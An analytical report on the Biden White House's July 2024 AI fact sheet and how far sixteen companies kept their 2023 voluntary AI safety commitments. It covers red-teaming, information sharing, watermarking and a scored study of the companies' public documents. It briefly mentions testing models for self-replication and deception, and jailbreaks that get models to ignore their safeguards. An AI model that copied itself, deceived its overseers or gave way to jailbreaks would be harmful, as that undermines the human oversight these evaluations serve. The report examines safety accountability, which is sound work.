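# The White House's July 2024 AI fact sheet and the companies' voluntary commitments after one year

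## The 2023 commitments and what the July 2024 fact sheet said about them

On 26 July 2024 the Biden White House announced that Apple had become the sixteenth company to sign its voluntary commitments on artificial intelligence. The commitments are eight pledges on safety, security and public trust, which the administration first obtained from leading AI developers in July 2023. Companies that sign agree, among other things, to test new models for dangerous abilities, to work toward sharing information about risks, and to make AI-generated images and sound recognisable as such.

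The announcement came in a fact sheet that the White House titled *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The document contains no account of the first signatories' progress in the year since they signed. One two-sentence paragraph covers the companies, noting that fifteen signed in 2023 and adding Apple. Nearly everything else concerns federal agencies' work under the executive order on AI that Biden signed in October 2023. The White House did not claim that any company had tested a model, watermarked an image or passed on a warning, so the evidence on those points has to come from other sources.

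### The eight commitments

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a short document of July 2023. In brief, the signatories agreed to:

1. put models through internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately probing a system for flaws and dangerous abilities, with the company's own staff and with outsiders;
2. work toward sharing information on risks with other companies and with governments;
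3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders (weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it);
4. encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses, for instance by paying bounties;
5. develop ways for people to tell when audio or visual content comes from an AI system;
6. publish reports on the capabilities, limits and appropriate uses of significant new models;
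7. prioritise research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy;
8. build advanced AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education about the technology.

Some pledges are more precise than others. On societal risks, companies "commit generally" to such things as empowering trust and safety teams and protecting children, and it is hard to see what would count as a breach. The pledges on red-teaming, information sharing and watermarking are more detailed, and much of what they require depends on their exact wording.

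### The duties on red-teaming, information sharing and watermarking

On red-teaming, the signatories agreed to develop a detailed testing regime, drawing partly on independent experts, "for all major public releases of new models within scope". The regime has to give "significant attention" to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as whether a model makes it easier to design or acquire a weapon;
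- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which can also serve defenders;
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including physical ones;
- the capacity of a model to copy itself;
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

The companies also pledged to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in public reports, but the pledge does not set a safety standard that a model must meet before release. A company could find a dangerous capability, report its testing and release the model anyway without breaking the pledge. Doing so would hardly be consistent with the preamble, in which the White House described a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them.

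The information-sharing pledge is softer. Companies agreed to "work toward" sharing, and the one concrete step is to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing common standards and good practice. Such a forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information on new capabilities, emerging threats and attempts to get around safeguards. A company could join a forum, share little through it and still argue that it had kept its word. Some press accounts made the duty sound firmer. Gardner (2024) wrote in Bloomberg's *Apple to adopt voluntary AI safeguards established by Biden* that the principles call on companies to share test results with governments, civil society and academia. Governments could read whatever the companies published about their models, but the text contains no separate obligation to give them test results, and companies are to engage with governments "as appropriate".

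Under the pledge, a company may use watermarks, provenance data or both. A watermark is a detectable signal embedded in AI-generated content, for example in the pixels of an image. Provenance data is information attached to a file that records how the file was made or edited. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, sets a widely used standard for such data. The watermark or provenance data should identify the service or model that produced the content but need not identify the user. The company must also build tools for checking whether content came from its system.

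The pledge covers only audio and visual content, not AI-written text. It also excludes the default voices of AI assistants and any content that people can readily distinguish from reality. It applies only to systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", and companies have no deadline for developing one.

### Three rounds of signing and a change of scope

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the first seven signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House presented this second round as a "bridge to government action" while it drafted the executive order. Apple signed alone in July 2024, the month after it unveiled its Apple Intelligence products.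 The White House's *Administration Actions on AI*, a later summary page, still gives seven companies plus eight and leaves Apple out.

The White House changed which models the commitments cover between the first and second rounds. In the July 2023 text, pledges that mention particular models apply only to generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which includes models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2. Read literally, this excluded every model then on the market. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead compares models with the most advanced one the company itself has produced.

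If a company's best model ranks fifth in the world and its next one ranks third, the September wording covers the new model, so the company has pledged to red-team it and publish a report on it. The July wording probably requires neither, but it doesn't specify whether "current" refers to the frontier in July 2023 or on the day of each release. The first reading would cover many later models as the whole field improved, while the second would only ever cover a new industry leader. This limit affects the pledges on red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarking and public reporting, but not the one on information sharing.

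Most of the specific duties in the July wording would not have applied to companies such as Adobe or Salesforce, which were not racing to build the world's most powerful model. The September text covers more models, so signing it committed these companies to some specific duties, but it also gives companies more room to argue about what they must do for each model. It has them attend to the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", makes red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy law and contractual obligations, and adds that different companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in AI development.

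It is unclear which of the two texts Apple signed. None of the links in the fact sheet leads to a text of the commitments, and reporters gave the pledges different starting dates. Ayyub and Shakil (2024), in *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks* for Reuters, dated them to July 2023, while Crouse (2024), in *Apple Joins Voluntary U.S. Government Commitment to AI Safety* for TechRepublic, dated them to September. Neither date settles what Apple agreed to, but the September text is more likely because it was newer. The difference could matter a good deal for Apple, which was about to build OpenAI's ChatGPT into its voice assistant, because the July wording might never have covered Apple's own models.

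Under either text, a company that ignored its pledges faced no penalty. Gardner wrote that the administration had to take companies at their word. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later scored all sixteen signatories and placed Apple last. They identified a design flaw in the commitments: nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the companies or to tell the public what the companies had done. The signatories agreed to publish reports on their new models but not on the commitments themselves, and most of the eight commitments did not require them to publish anything.

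The White House intended the arrangement to be temporary. Under both texts, the commitments last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force, and in July 2023 the administration called them only a first step toward binding obligations. When Apple signed a year later, Congress had passed no such law.

### What the fact sheet contains

The fact sheet's date was tied to Biden's executive order on AI and had little to do with the anniversary of the commitments. It came out on 26 July 2024, 270 days after Biden signed the order, which had set a batch of deadlines for that day. The White House said agencies had met all of them, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted 17 directives completed by nearly a dozen agencies. The public could not inspect all of this work. FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* noted that the administration had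 marked some guidance on AI training data as complete, though it did not appear to be available anywhere, and that a national security memorandum had gone to the president but was not yet public. The administration also had a political reason to keep to the timetable. Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) reported the argument that a Trump administration would find the order harder to repeal once agencies had done most of the work, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

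After the paragraph on Apple, the fact sheet lists nineteen items in four groups. Several cover the same subjects as the companies' pledges, so the two are easy to confuse.

The item closest to red-teaming is a set of draft guidelines for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the US AI Safety Institute. The institute was set up to evaluate advanced AI models within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Mondaq's *NIST issues new AI risk mitigation guidelines and software* gives the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and has abilities that can pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. According to FedScoop, the draft's aims include anticipating misuse, managing that risk before a model's release, preventing theft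 of the model and collecting information on misuse after release. Much of this resembles the commitments, but the guidelines were voluntary and at an early stage. The public had until 9 September to comment, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* shows that a second draft was still open for comment in March 2025.

Two further items deal with testing. The Energy Department was using its testbeds to evaluate AI models for risks to critical infrastructure, energy security and national security. The Defense and Homeland Security departments reported on pilot projects that tested the government's own software, using AI to address vulnerabilities in government networks.

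Only one sentence in the fact sheet corresponds to the watermarking commitment. It states that NIST had sent the White House a report on tools and techniques for reducing the risks of synthetic content, meaning content that AI generates or alters. The fact sheet mentions no company's watermark. On related subjects, the government had given more than 80 research teams access to computing and other AI resources, for purposes that included deepfake detection, and two White House offices had called on technology companies to curb image-based sexual abuse, including AI-generated images. The White House did not report how any company had responded to that call.

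On information sharing, the closest item in the fact sheet is a new global network of AI safety institutes and similar government-backed offices, which the White House expected to speed up the exchange of critical information. That exchange is between governments. Companies had a separate duty to inform the US government. FedScoop noted that the administration had earlier used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry, to make companies with large models disclose their safety measures. The fact sheet does not include what they disclosed.

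The remaining items relate less closely to the commitments. The administration had hired more than 200 people for AI work in government, up from about 150 in April. The Education Department had published a guide for makers of classroom tools, and the patent office had issued guidance on AI inventions. The National Science Foundation was putting $23 million into privacy-enhancing technologies. The United States had sponsored a United Nations resolution on AI, and 55 nations now endorsed the US declaration on military uses of AI. The Commerce Department had also prepared a report on models whose weights are widely available. When it came out, Hogan Lovells' *NIST and NTIA publish key resources on AI risk management and safety* summarised its advice as holding off on regulation and monitoring developments. The fact sheet ends with a table that the White House introduced as a summary of activities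 federal agencies had completed.

### What officials said elsewhere

In a comment to *MIT Technology Review* in the summer of 2024, White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson thanked the leading companies for their progress on the commitments. The magazine had asked the first seven signatories for their own accounts. Patterson's praise was general and does not appear in the fact sheet.

In Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI commitments*, Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, called Apple's signature "a natural outgrowth" of its product launch in June and took it as a sign that the commitments had become "the cornerstone of responsible AI innovation". That claim concerns how many companies had accepted the pledges and doesn't address how well they had kept them. Buchanan's one figure for performance, "100% of deliverables on schedule",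 referred to the government's own tasks under the executive order. Buchanan conceded that executive authority had limits and said "We will need Congress to act", but doubted that much legislation would pass in an election year.

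## What the companies reported and how reporters and outside experts judged it

MIT Technology Review asked the seven companies that first signed the commitments in July 2023 what they had done about each one. Six answered, and Inflection declined. *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (Heikkila, 2024) presented the answers on 22 July, four days before the White House published its fact sheet, with comments from outside experts and a verdict on each commitment.

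| Commitment | Verdict after one year |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Good |
| Information sharing | More work needed |
| Security of model weights | Good |
| Outside reporting of vulnerabilities | More work needed |
| Watermarking and provenance data | Good |
| Public reporting on models | More work needed |
| Research on societal risks | Very good |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | Very good |

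Heikkila judged the companies as a group, so the verdicts do not show which ones did well or badly. Much of the evidence came from the companies themselves. Heikkila gave the two highest marks to the commitments that are easiest to meet, since a large AI company can nearly always point to a paper on bias or a project in medicine. The lowest marks all went to commitments that require companies to disclose information to outsiders or let outsiders find it themselves.

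Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan, said the companies showed "some good practices towards their own products" but were "nowhere near" where they needed to be on governance and the protection of rights (quoted in Hindi, 2024, *Hickok*).

Google, Amazon, Salesforce and Anthropic published their own progress statements. *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024) summarises updates that the regulatory news service MLex gathered from the first seven signatories in November 2024. A month later, researchers at New York University's Brennan Center for Justice wrote to signatories asking for evidence of progress. Amazon (Schrantz, 2025), Google, Inflection, OpenAI, Palantir and Stability AI replied with accounts of their work on the White House commitments. Microsoft's reply dealt only with a separate accord on AI and elections.

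### Red-teaming

Heikkila cited Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as one example of outside testing. Anthropic later told Miller that experts at the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch and shared their results with the US institute. OpenAI told the Brennan Center that METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, had helped assess GPT-4o and a later model, o1. It said it had also given the British and American institutes early access to a research version of o1. These claims are somewhat credible because each names an outside body that could contradict it.

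Much of the rest is a count of activities. Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, an update from autumn 2023, lists a public red-teaming event that drew over 2,000 people and an internal one that produced more than 2,600 conversations with a model. Salesforce had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones by September 2024, according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who commented on the replies for Heikkila, argued more generally that a list of actions is not enough and that companies should also show that the actions have their intended effect. Salesforce came closest to this in its statement on the White House commitments, which credited red-teaming with product improvements that included a 35% cut in toxic, biased or unsafe outputs for a single marketing feature.

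In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies' safety work, said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, one of the five risk areas in the red-teaming pledge. Meta confirmed that it ran no specific test for this, but its spokesperson said the company did assess whether models could carry out cyber operations on their own, which could be treated as a precursor. That is a reasonable proxy, but the pledge lists cyber capabilities and self-copying separately. Meta could have argued that the July 2023 wording did not cover its models, but it did not do so in the answer Transformer reported.

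The same article drew on a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o through internal testing in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch, and that "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI says more than 70 external experts helped to assess the model's risks. Both accounts can be true, since the number of experts does not show how long they had or whether their findings could still have delayed the release. The pledge sets no minimum time for testing. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and dates the system card, its public report on the model's testing and limits, to August.

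Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told Transformer that even where companies claimed comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders did not know the results or exactly what the testers were looking for. Companies that publish system cards partly address this complaint, but they decide what the cards include.

Smaller signatories had less to report. Stability AI told the Brennan Center that it set up its internal red-teaming programme in June 2024, nine months after signing. Palantir said it does not focus on building foundation models and offered a paper on testing workflows that use other companies' models. Inflection's chief executive, Sean White, told Miller in November 2024 that the company was continuing to work on "internal and external red-teaming". But in January 2025, a year and a half after signing, Inflection wrote that it was still "exploring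 ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models.

### Information sharing

The companies mainly cited their membership in groups as evidence that they had kept this pledge. Joining was enough to meet the pledge if it is read literally. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon joined later. The companies also took part in a consortium that NIST set up to support the US AI Safety Institute.

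It is much harder to find out what information companies shared through these bodies. Amazon told Miller that it had helped to host workshops on biological threats and third-party evaluations. The pledge is about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, but other entries have little to do with either. Google reported under this heading that it had run a kiosk on its Bard chatbot and safety at a conference of state legislators, where it also "sat for a fireside chat". Salesforce cited more than 20 articles it had published, on subjects such as using AI ethically, in its statement on the White House commitments.

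OpenAI reported work closer to the pledge's purpose. After signing, it started a working group within the Frontier Model Forum to let AI developers warn one another in confidence about dangerous capabilities, including self-replication and deception. In January 2025 it still described this mechanism in the future tense, writing about what it "will aim to enable". OpenAI had also shared intelligence on covert influence operations with governments and other companies, although it listed this work under the commitment on society's greatest challenges.

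Warnings of this kind are often confidential, for good reason, so a company could keep this pledge well with almost no public evidence of it. Heikkila's "more work needed" is therefore a judgement on what outsiders could see.

### Watermarking and provenance data

The companies had finished watermarking products to report. Heikkila's account included Google's SynthID, Meta's Stable Signature and the invisible watermarks in images from Amazon's Titan generator. Google launched SynthID in beta for images in 2023, and by January 2025 it reported that the tool also covered audio, video and text, although the pledge does not require watermarks on text. Amazon's one-year statement described its image watermark as a way to help reduce the spread of disinformation, and the company told Miller that the watermark was on by default.

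Several companies added provenance data in the C2PA format. OpenAI attached it to images from DALL-E 3 and videos from Sora, and put an audio watermark into its voice model. Microsoft told Miller that it had automatically attached provenance data to DALL-E 3 images since late 2023. Schrantz reported that Amazon's newer Nova models had watermarks in images and video, and C2PA data in the images. Stability AI tags images and video that customers generate through its online interface, but did not say in its statement that this also applies to copies of its models that people download and run themselves. OpenAI conceded that people can strip provenance data from a file, though they cannot easily fake it.

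These claims are the easiest in the set for outsiders to check, because anyone with access to a generator can make an image and look for the signal, as researchers later did.

Other signatories described no watermark. In the watermarking entry of its statement on the White House commitments, Salesforce cited more than 350 ethics reviews of its AI products. Palantir wrote about tracking where its customers' data comes from. Inflection said it had no formal watermarking system and was still studying the options. As late as July 2026, Anthropic wrote only that it had worked with others to explore watermarking and was preparing to comply with the law. None of this necessarily breaks the pledge, and its exemptions probably cover Anthropic, which describes the outputs of its Claude models as text and text-to-speech.

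### Bug bounties and public reports

Stein-Perlman told Transformer that OpenAI's bug bounty programme excluded problems with its models, and that those of Google, Microsoft and Meta left out important concerns such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. But he said the commitment was worded so vaguely that such a programme "arguably complies". Overall, he thought most companies technically met most commitments, often weakly.

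The sums companies quote for these programmes are therefore a poor guide. Salesforce's $18.9 million covers security flaws across all its technology. The $12 million in Google's 2023 update went to people who tested its products in the year before it signed the commitments.

According to Miller, Ben Buchanan of the White House said at a September 2024 event that the companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a model card or transparency report with each major new system. Heikkila had given the same commitment one of her lowest marks. The two may have applied different standards, since a company can publish a card every time and still leave out much of what a reader needs. EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission that OpenAI had stopped publishing any details of the data behind its newer models, but the commitment does not require companies to disclose training data. Salesforce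 said in its statement on the White House commitments that it publishes model cards for some of its predictive models, but the pledge concerns generative models.

### How far to trust the companies' own accounts

Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy lab at the University of California, told MIT Technology Review that the companies are "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated". CITRIS's *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies’ self-regulation* repeats the quote. The companies choose which activities to count under each commitment, so a kiosk can appear in the same list as a forum for safety research.

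A company's statement is decent evidence that a product exists, or that a named institute had access to a model, because a false claim of that kind would be easy to expose. Admissions are even more credible; Inflection, for example, had nothing to gain by writing that it lacked a watermark. Self-reports are close to worthless as evidence of the quality of testing, or of risks that a company found and did not mention, because readers have nothing to compare them with. Miller noticed that the word "audit" appeared in none of the companies' updates. IBM, in a statement quoted in FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, listed mandatory third-party audits among the burdensome regulations it opposed.

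The Brennan Center faced these limits when it tried to rate companies based on such replies. It had told companies that its report would cover both the White House commitments and the elections accord, which 27 companies had signed in Munich in February 2024. The published report, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), rates only the accord. In the appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the researchers explain that they accepted the companies' written claims as truthful and did not check them against outside information, a weakness that would also have affected ratings of the White House commitments. Only twelve companies answered their request, and the researchers concluded that outsiders often could not verify the progress companies claimed. They recommended a common fund to pay for independent audits.

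Google and OpenAI went through the eight commitments one by one. Anthropic (2024) combined its various voluntary pledges into a single overview, on the grounds that they overlap, which makes it harder to find how the company did on any one White House commitment.

### Whether the commitments changed what companies did

Bommasani also objected that the companies might have done all this anyway, and some of their own dates support him. Google said at its developer conference in May 2023, two months before it signed, that it was building watermarking into its models. Under research on societal risks, OpenAI listed a grant programme it had announced that month. Palantir's bug bounty goes back to 2019. FedScoop noted that many of the commitments dealt with issues the companies were likely to work on in any case. Prem Trivedi, a policy director at the think tank New America, told FedScoop that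 they were not "game-changing commitments".

Other steps came after the signing, including Stability AI's red-teaming programme. The founders of the Frontier Model Forum announced it within days, and OpenAI linked the working group on dangerous capabilities to the commitments. Even so, it is uncertain whether the commitments caused these steps, because the same companies were signing other pledges, including the elections accord and safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and were under pressure from Biden's executive order. The clearest effect may be the progress reports. FedScoop took the updates from Google and Salesforce as some evidence that the commitments had pushed companies to be more open, and it is hard to see why either company would otherwise have organised a public report around these eight points.

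Several people told Transformer that voluntary pledges were a good first step because they are faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action. Chris Painter of METR doubted that the voluntary approach could last, and expected that "we're going to need external assessments with teeth". Miller reports that David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, told a Senate committee that voluntary self-regulation was a myth. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, testified that companies were putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing.

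After Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would stick to the commitments. Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia indicated they would. Amazon, IBM, Salesforce and OpenAI sent more general statements, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. In March 2025, People of Color in Tech (2025) reported that the White House commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's web page on its voluntary pledges. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the removal was unintentional and that the company still followed the commitments.

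## A scored study of sixteen companies' public documents

Wang and three colleagues, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, name eight signatories that had published something about how they were keeping the commitments. The researchers did not always accept those companies' claims. To compare all sixteen companies on the same terms, they turned the commitments into a list of questions and answered them from company documents.

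### How the researchers scored the companies

The study split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question tied to a quote from the text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Each commitment has between two and seven indicators, and scoring sixteen companies on all 30 gives 480 marks.

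For each company, the researchers gathered blog posts, technical reports, model cards, bug bounty pages, product policies and safety frameworks available by 31 December 2024. They then ran a scripted query for every company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, and reviewed the pages it returned. They used only what companies had deliberately disclosed and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

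Two of the researchers scored all 480 pairs independently, recording a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and all four researchers settled the other 117 by discussion. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but two people answering such questions at random would agree about half the time. They attribute many of the disagreements to ambiguous wording in the commitments and uneven company documentation. They also refined their criteria as they scored. A gap of one or two points between companies is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

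A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, which does not prove that the company did nothing. A point doesn't prove good conduct either. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Scores by company and by subject

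OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). IBM was next with 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. These scores are the same in the September 2025 preprint and in the paper Wang and colleagues published at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society.

The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. Membership could earn a company two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, but together these are worth less than 7 percentage points of the 33.7-point gap. The researchers also found that the July 2023 signatories scored higher than the September group, and they suspect this is because the commitments fit the first group's business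 better.

Commitments with more indicators count more toward the overall score. Public reporting has seven indicators, while the commitment on outside reporting of vulnerabilities has two. When all eight commitments are weighted equally, as in one table in the September preprint, the average company scores 49% and Microsoft moves ahead of Google.

The companies averaged 35% for red-teaming in the same preprint. Seven companies got the point for internal red-teaming and eight for external red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering all the risk areas in the pledge. Google missed that point because its technical report on Gemini did not cover the effects of tool use and interaction with other systems. Amazon did not cover those effects either, and it had also shown no testing for self-replication.

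Some of these marks look inconsistent. Cohere earned its external red-teaming point by taking part in a public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. IBM hired an outside company to red-team its Granite model but received no point, because it did not explain how the work was done. The note behind Anthropic's point for risk coverage lists national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use, though a separate note mentions Anthropic's tests for autonomous replication.

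The companies averaged 53% on information sharing. All sixteen got the point for joining a forum, because they all belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with government, because they had agreed to give the institute access to models. The researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure, so they rejected Meta's argument that it had met the pledge by publishing material about its models. They therefore had to look for public evidence of private exchanges, and in practice much of the score depends on which groups a company had joined.

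The 92% average for watermarking is inflated because half of the companies had no flagship model that generated audio or images, and the researchers gave them full marks by default. Inflection therefore scored 100% without a formal watermarking system, and those four points made up more than a third of its total of eleven. Among the eight companies that did have such models, the average was about 84%. Six of them got full marks, Stability AI got three points out of four, and Apple got none. Amazon's full marks also include a default point for audio, which its Nova models do not generate.

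The companies averaged 34% on outside reporting of vulnerabilities, and eight scored zero. These zeros are stronger evidence of inaction than most, because a bug bounty attracts few reports if nobody knows about it. A company has much better reasons to keep its protections for model weights secret.

### How Apple scored 4 out of 30

Apple earned its four points by belonging to the institute's consortium, reporting what its models can do, publishing research on AI safety, and working on privacy, including Private Cloud Compute, a system for processing AI requests privately.

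Apple got no points for red-teaming, although its 2024 technical report described some. According to Wang and colleagues, the report covered manual and automatic red-teaming but did not mention which risk areas the testers examined, so Apple lost the point for internal work. Adobe lost the same point for the same reason. Apple had also run projects with outside participants, but the researchers did not think its public description showed the "detailed" regime that the pledge requires. They found no evidence on the third indicator, coverage of the listed risks.

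On information sharing, Apple got the one point that every company got. The researchers found no evidence that it shared information with other companies or with government. They also gave it no point for a forum that shares information on risks, because they saw no sign that the consortium shares sensitive information restricted to its members.

Apple scored zero on watermarking. It intended to label AI-generated images in their metadata, but the researchers found no evidence that it had started. They also found no audio watermark, no tool for detecting Apple's own output and no work with industry peers on a technical framework. A company with no image or audio models would have received all four points by default, which would have doubled Apple's total.

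One of Apple's zeros may be a mistake. Apple scored zero on the indicator for reporting safety evaluations, but the note beside the score seems to support awarding the point: Apple "reports safety evaluations", including how its models respond to adversarial prompts and how harmful human raters found their output. The September 2025 revision keeps both the zero and the note. Cohere also scored zero on this indicator, and the researchers explained that its tests did not target severe risks such as weapons and child safety. They may have held Apple to the same standard and left out the reason. With the extra point, Apple would have 5 of 30 points, or 16.7%, still 20 percentage points behind the next companies.

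Apple also had only five months between signing and the cut-off, while every other signatory had more than fifteen. The researchers acknowledge this but did not adjust the scores. Apple's score is good evidence that the company had published very little by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence about what it was doing internally.

### Why the scores clash with the magazine's verdicts

The researchers write that their findings "largely agree" with the verdicts in MIT Technology Review. That is partly true across all sixteen companies, but the magazine had answers from only six. For those six, averages calculated from the table in the September preprint look very different.

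| Commitment | Magazine's verdict, July 2024 | Average score of the six companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Good | 67% |
| Information sharing | More work needed | 83% |
| Security of model weights | Good | 44% |
| Outside reporting of vulnerabilities | More work needed | 75% |
| Watermarking and provenance data | Good | 100% |
| Public reporting on models | More work needed | 81% |
| Research on societal risks | Very good | 75% |
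| Work on society's greatest challenges | Very good | 50% |

The three commitments that the magazine rated worst have an average score of about 80%, while the two it rated best average about 63%. Weight security, which the magazine called good, has the lowest score of any commitment.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two reviews counted different things. All six companies belonged to both the Frontier Model Forum and the consortium, which earned them three of the four points on information sharing. The magazine rated them lower because little of the actual sharing was visible. On model weight security, the magazine relied on the companies' replies, whereas the researchers wanted published evidence that specific protections applied to the flagship model, and Meta scored zero. On society's greatest challenges, the researchers gave Amazon no point for services it sold to drug developers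 because these were commercial. They also gave no company the point for helping citizens understand AI.

A yes-or-no mark also doesn't show how much a company did. Google got a point for extending its bug bounty to generative AI, regardless of what the programme left out. A company can score highly and still have "more work needed" if the indicators are easy to meet. The researchers also counted documents from the five months after the magazine's article, so the study and the article cover different periods.

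The two reviews are not fully independent. Bommasani commented on the companies' replies for the magazine and then co-wrote the study, and its acknowledgements include thanks to Heikkila. For information sharing, the magazine's verdict is probably the better guide to whether the pledge achieved its purpose, because joining a forum was so easy. The study is more useful for comparing companies, which the magazine did not attempt.

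### Averages that change between versions

Wang and colleagues give the overall average as 52% in the abstract listed by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, 53% in the abstract of the September 2025 preprint, and 54% in the AIES abstract. The main text of both the preprint and the AIES paper has 53.3%, which matches the preprint's table of marks. The company scores listed in the text average 52.5%, because the text has lower totals for Palantir and Scale AI than the table does.

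Weight security has a larger discrepancy. All three abstracts give an average of 17%, but the main text of the preprint and the AIES paper gives 22.9%. Palantir's score accounts for the whole difference. Both papers list Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero and state that no company got full marks, yet the preprint's table gives Palantir all three points. The average is 22.9% with those points and 16.7% without them. Weight security is the weakest commitment on either figure, and the discrepancy doesn't change the order of the top six companies or Apple's last place.

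### The case for secrecy and the researchers' recommendations

Companies can object that they lose points for sensible secrecy when a study scores only public documents. Wang and colleagues accept that full transparency about weight security could undermine that security, and that a company may not be free to disclose information it has shared with a government or a competitor. But they argue that because at least one company met each weight-security indicator, the others could probably disclose as much without harm.

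The security objection to disclosure is weaker when a company would reveal only that a protection exists. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider risk programme, and this alone would hardly help a thief. IBM sells security services to its clients but did not clearly state that it used the same protections for its own models, which also seems safe to reveal. The objection is stronger for details that would show whether a protection works. For those, a confidential check by a qualified outsider makes more sense than publication.

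A questionnaire can reveal practices that companies haven't published, but companies can ignore it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from advanced technology, had seven outside reviewers grade nine AI companies on 37 indicators in 2026, using public material and a survey. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), five companies completed the survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

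The researchers make three recommendations for future commitments. They want precise wording, with a specific goal and a statement of what evidence would show that a company has met it. Their 117 disputed marks support this, as does the vague wording on bug bounties that Stein-Perlman criticised in Transformer. Stricter wording would reduce the flexibility that makes voluntary pledges quick to agree, and companies might refuse to sign. A precise commitment can also become a formality, as the duty to join a forum did.

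The study also recommends commitments tailored to each company or its place in the supply chain. It made little sense to ask companies that largely do not develop models to tighten security around model weights. The White House had already begun to tailor commitments in 2024, when its commitments on image-based sexual abuse gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations. Tailoring would also have avoided awarding points for watermarking to companies with nothing to watermark. However, each company might bargain for the duties it finds easiest.

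The third recommendation is public verification, for instance through a report six months after signing on what a company did under each commitment and whether it changed its behaviour as a result. This is the most important of the three, because even precise and well-targeted pledges have limited use if nobody can check them. The researchers point to Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments as a promising example because it links pledges to actions.

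Even a standard report would be a company's own account of itself. Salesforce counted its bug bounty toward the commitment on outside reporting, but the researchers rejected the claim because the company had not said that the programme covered its AI systems. They could see that gap in the public description, but an outsider would need access to the company's internal records to check an insider threat programme.

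## What later tests and conduct show

Wang and colleagues scored what companies had published by the end of 2024. Since then, outsiders have tested some of the companies' products, most extensively for watermarking.

### Marks in AI-generated images

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators. They found 40 through Google Search and Apple's App Store, and ten on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They made at least two images with each generator, one from a neutral prompt and one from a request for a deepfake, and checked the files for hidden watermarks, provenance data and other metadata. Only 19 of the 50 generators (38%) added machine-readable marks to their images, and five of those marked some images but not others.

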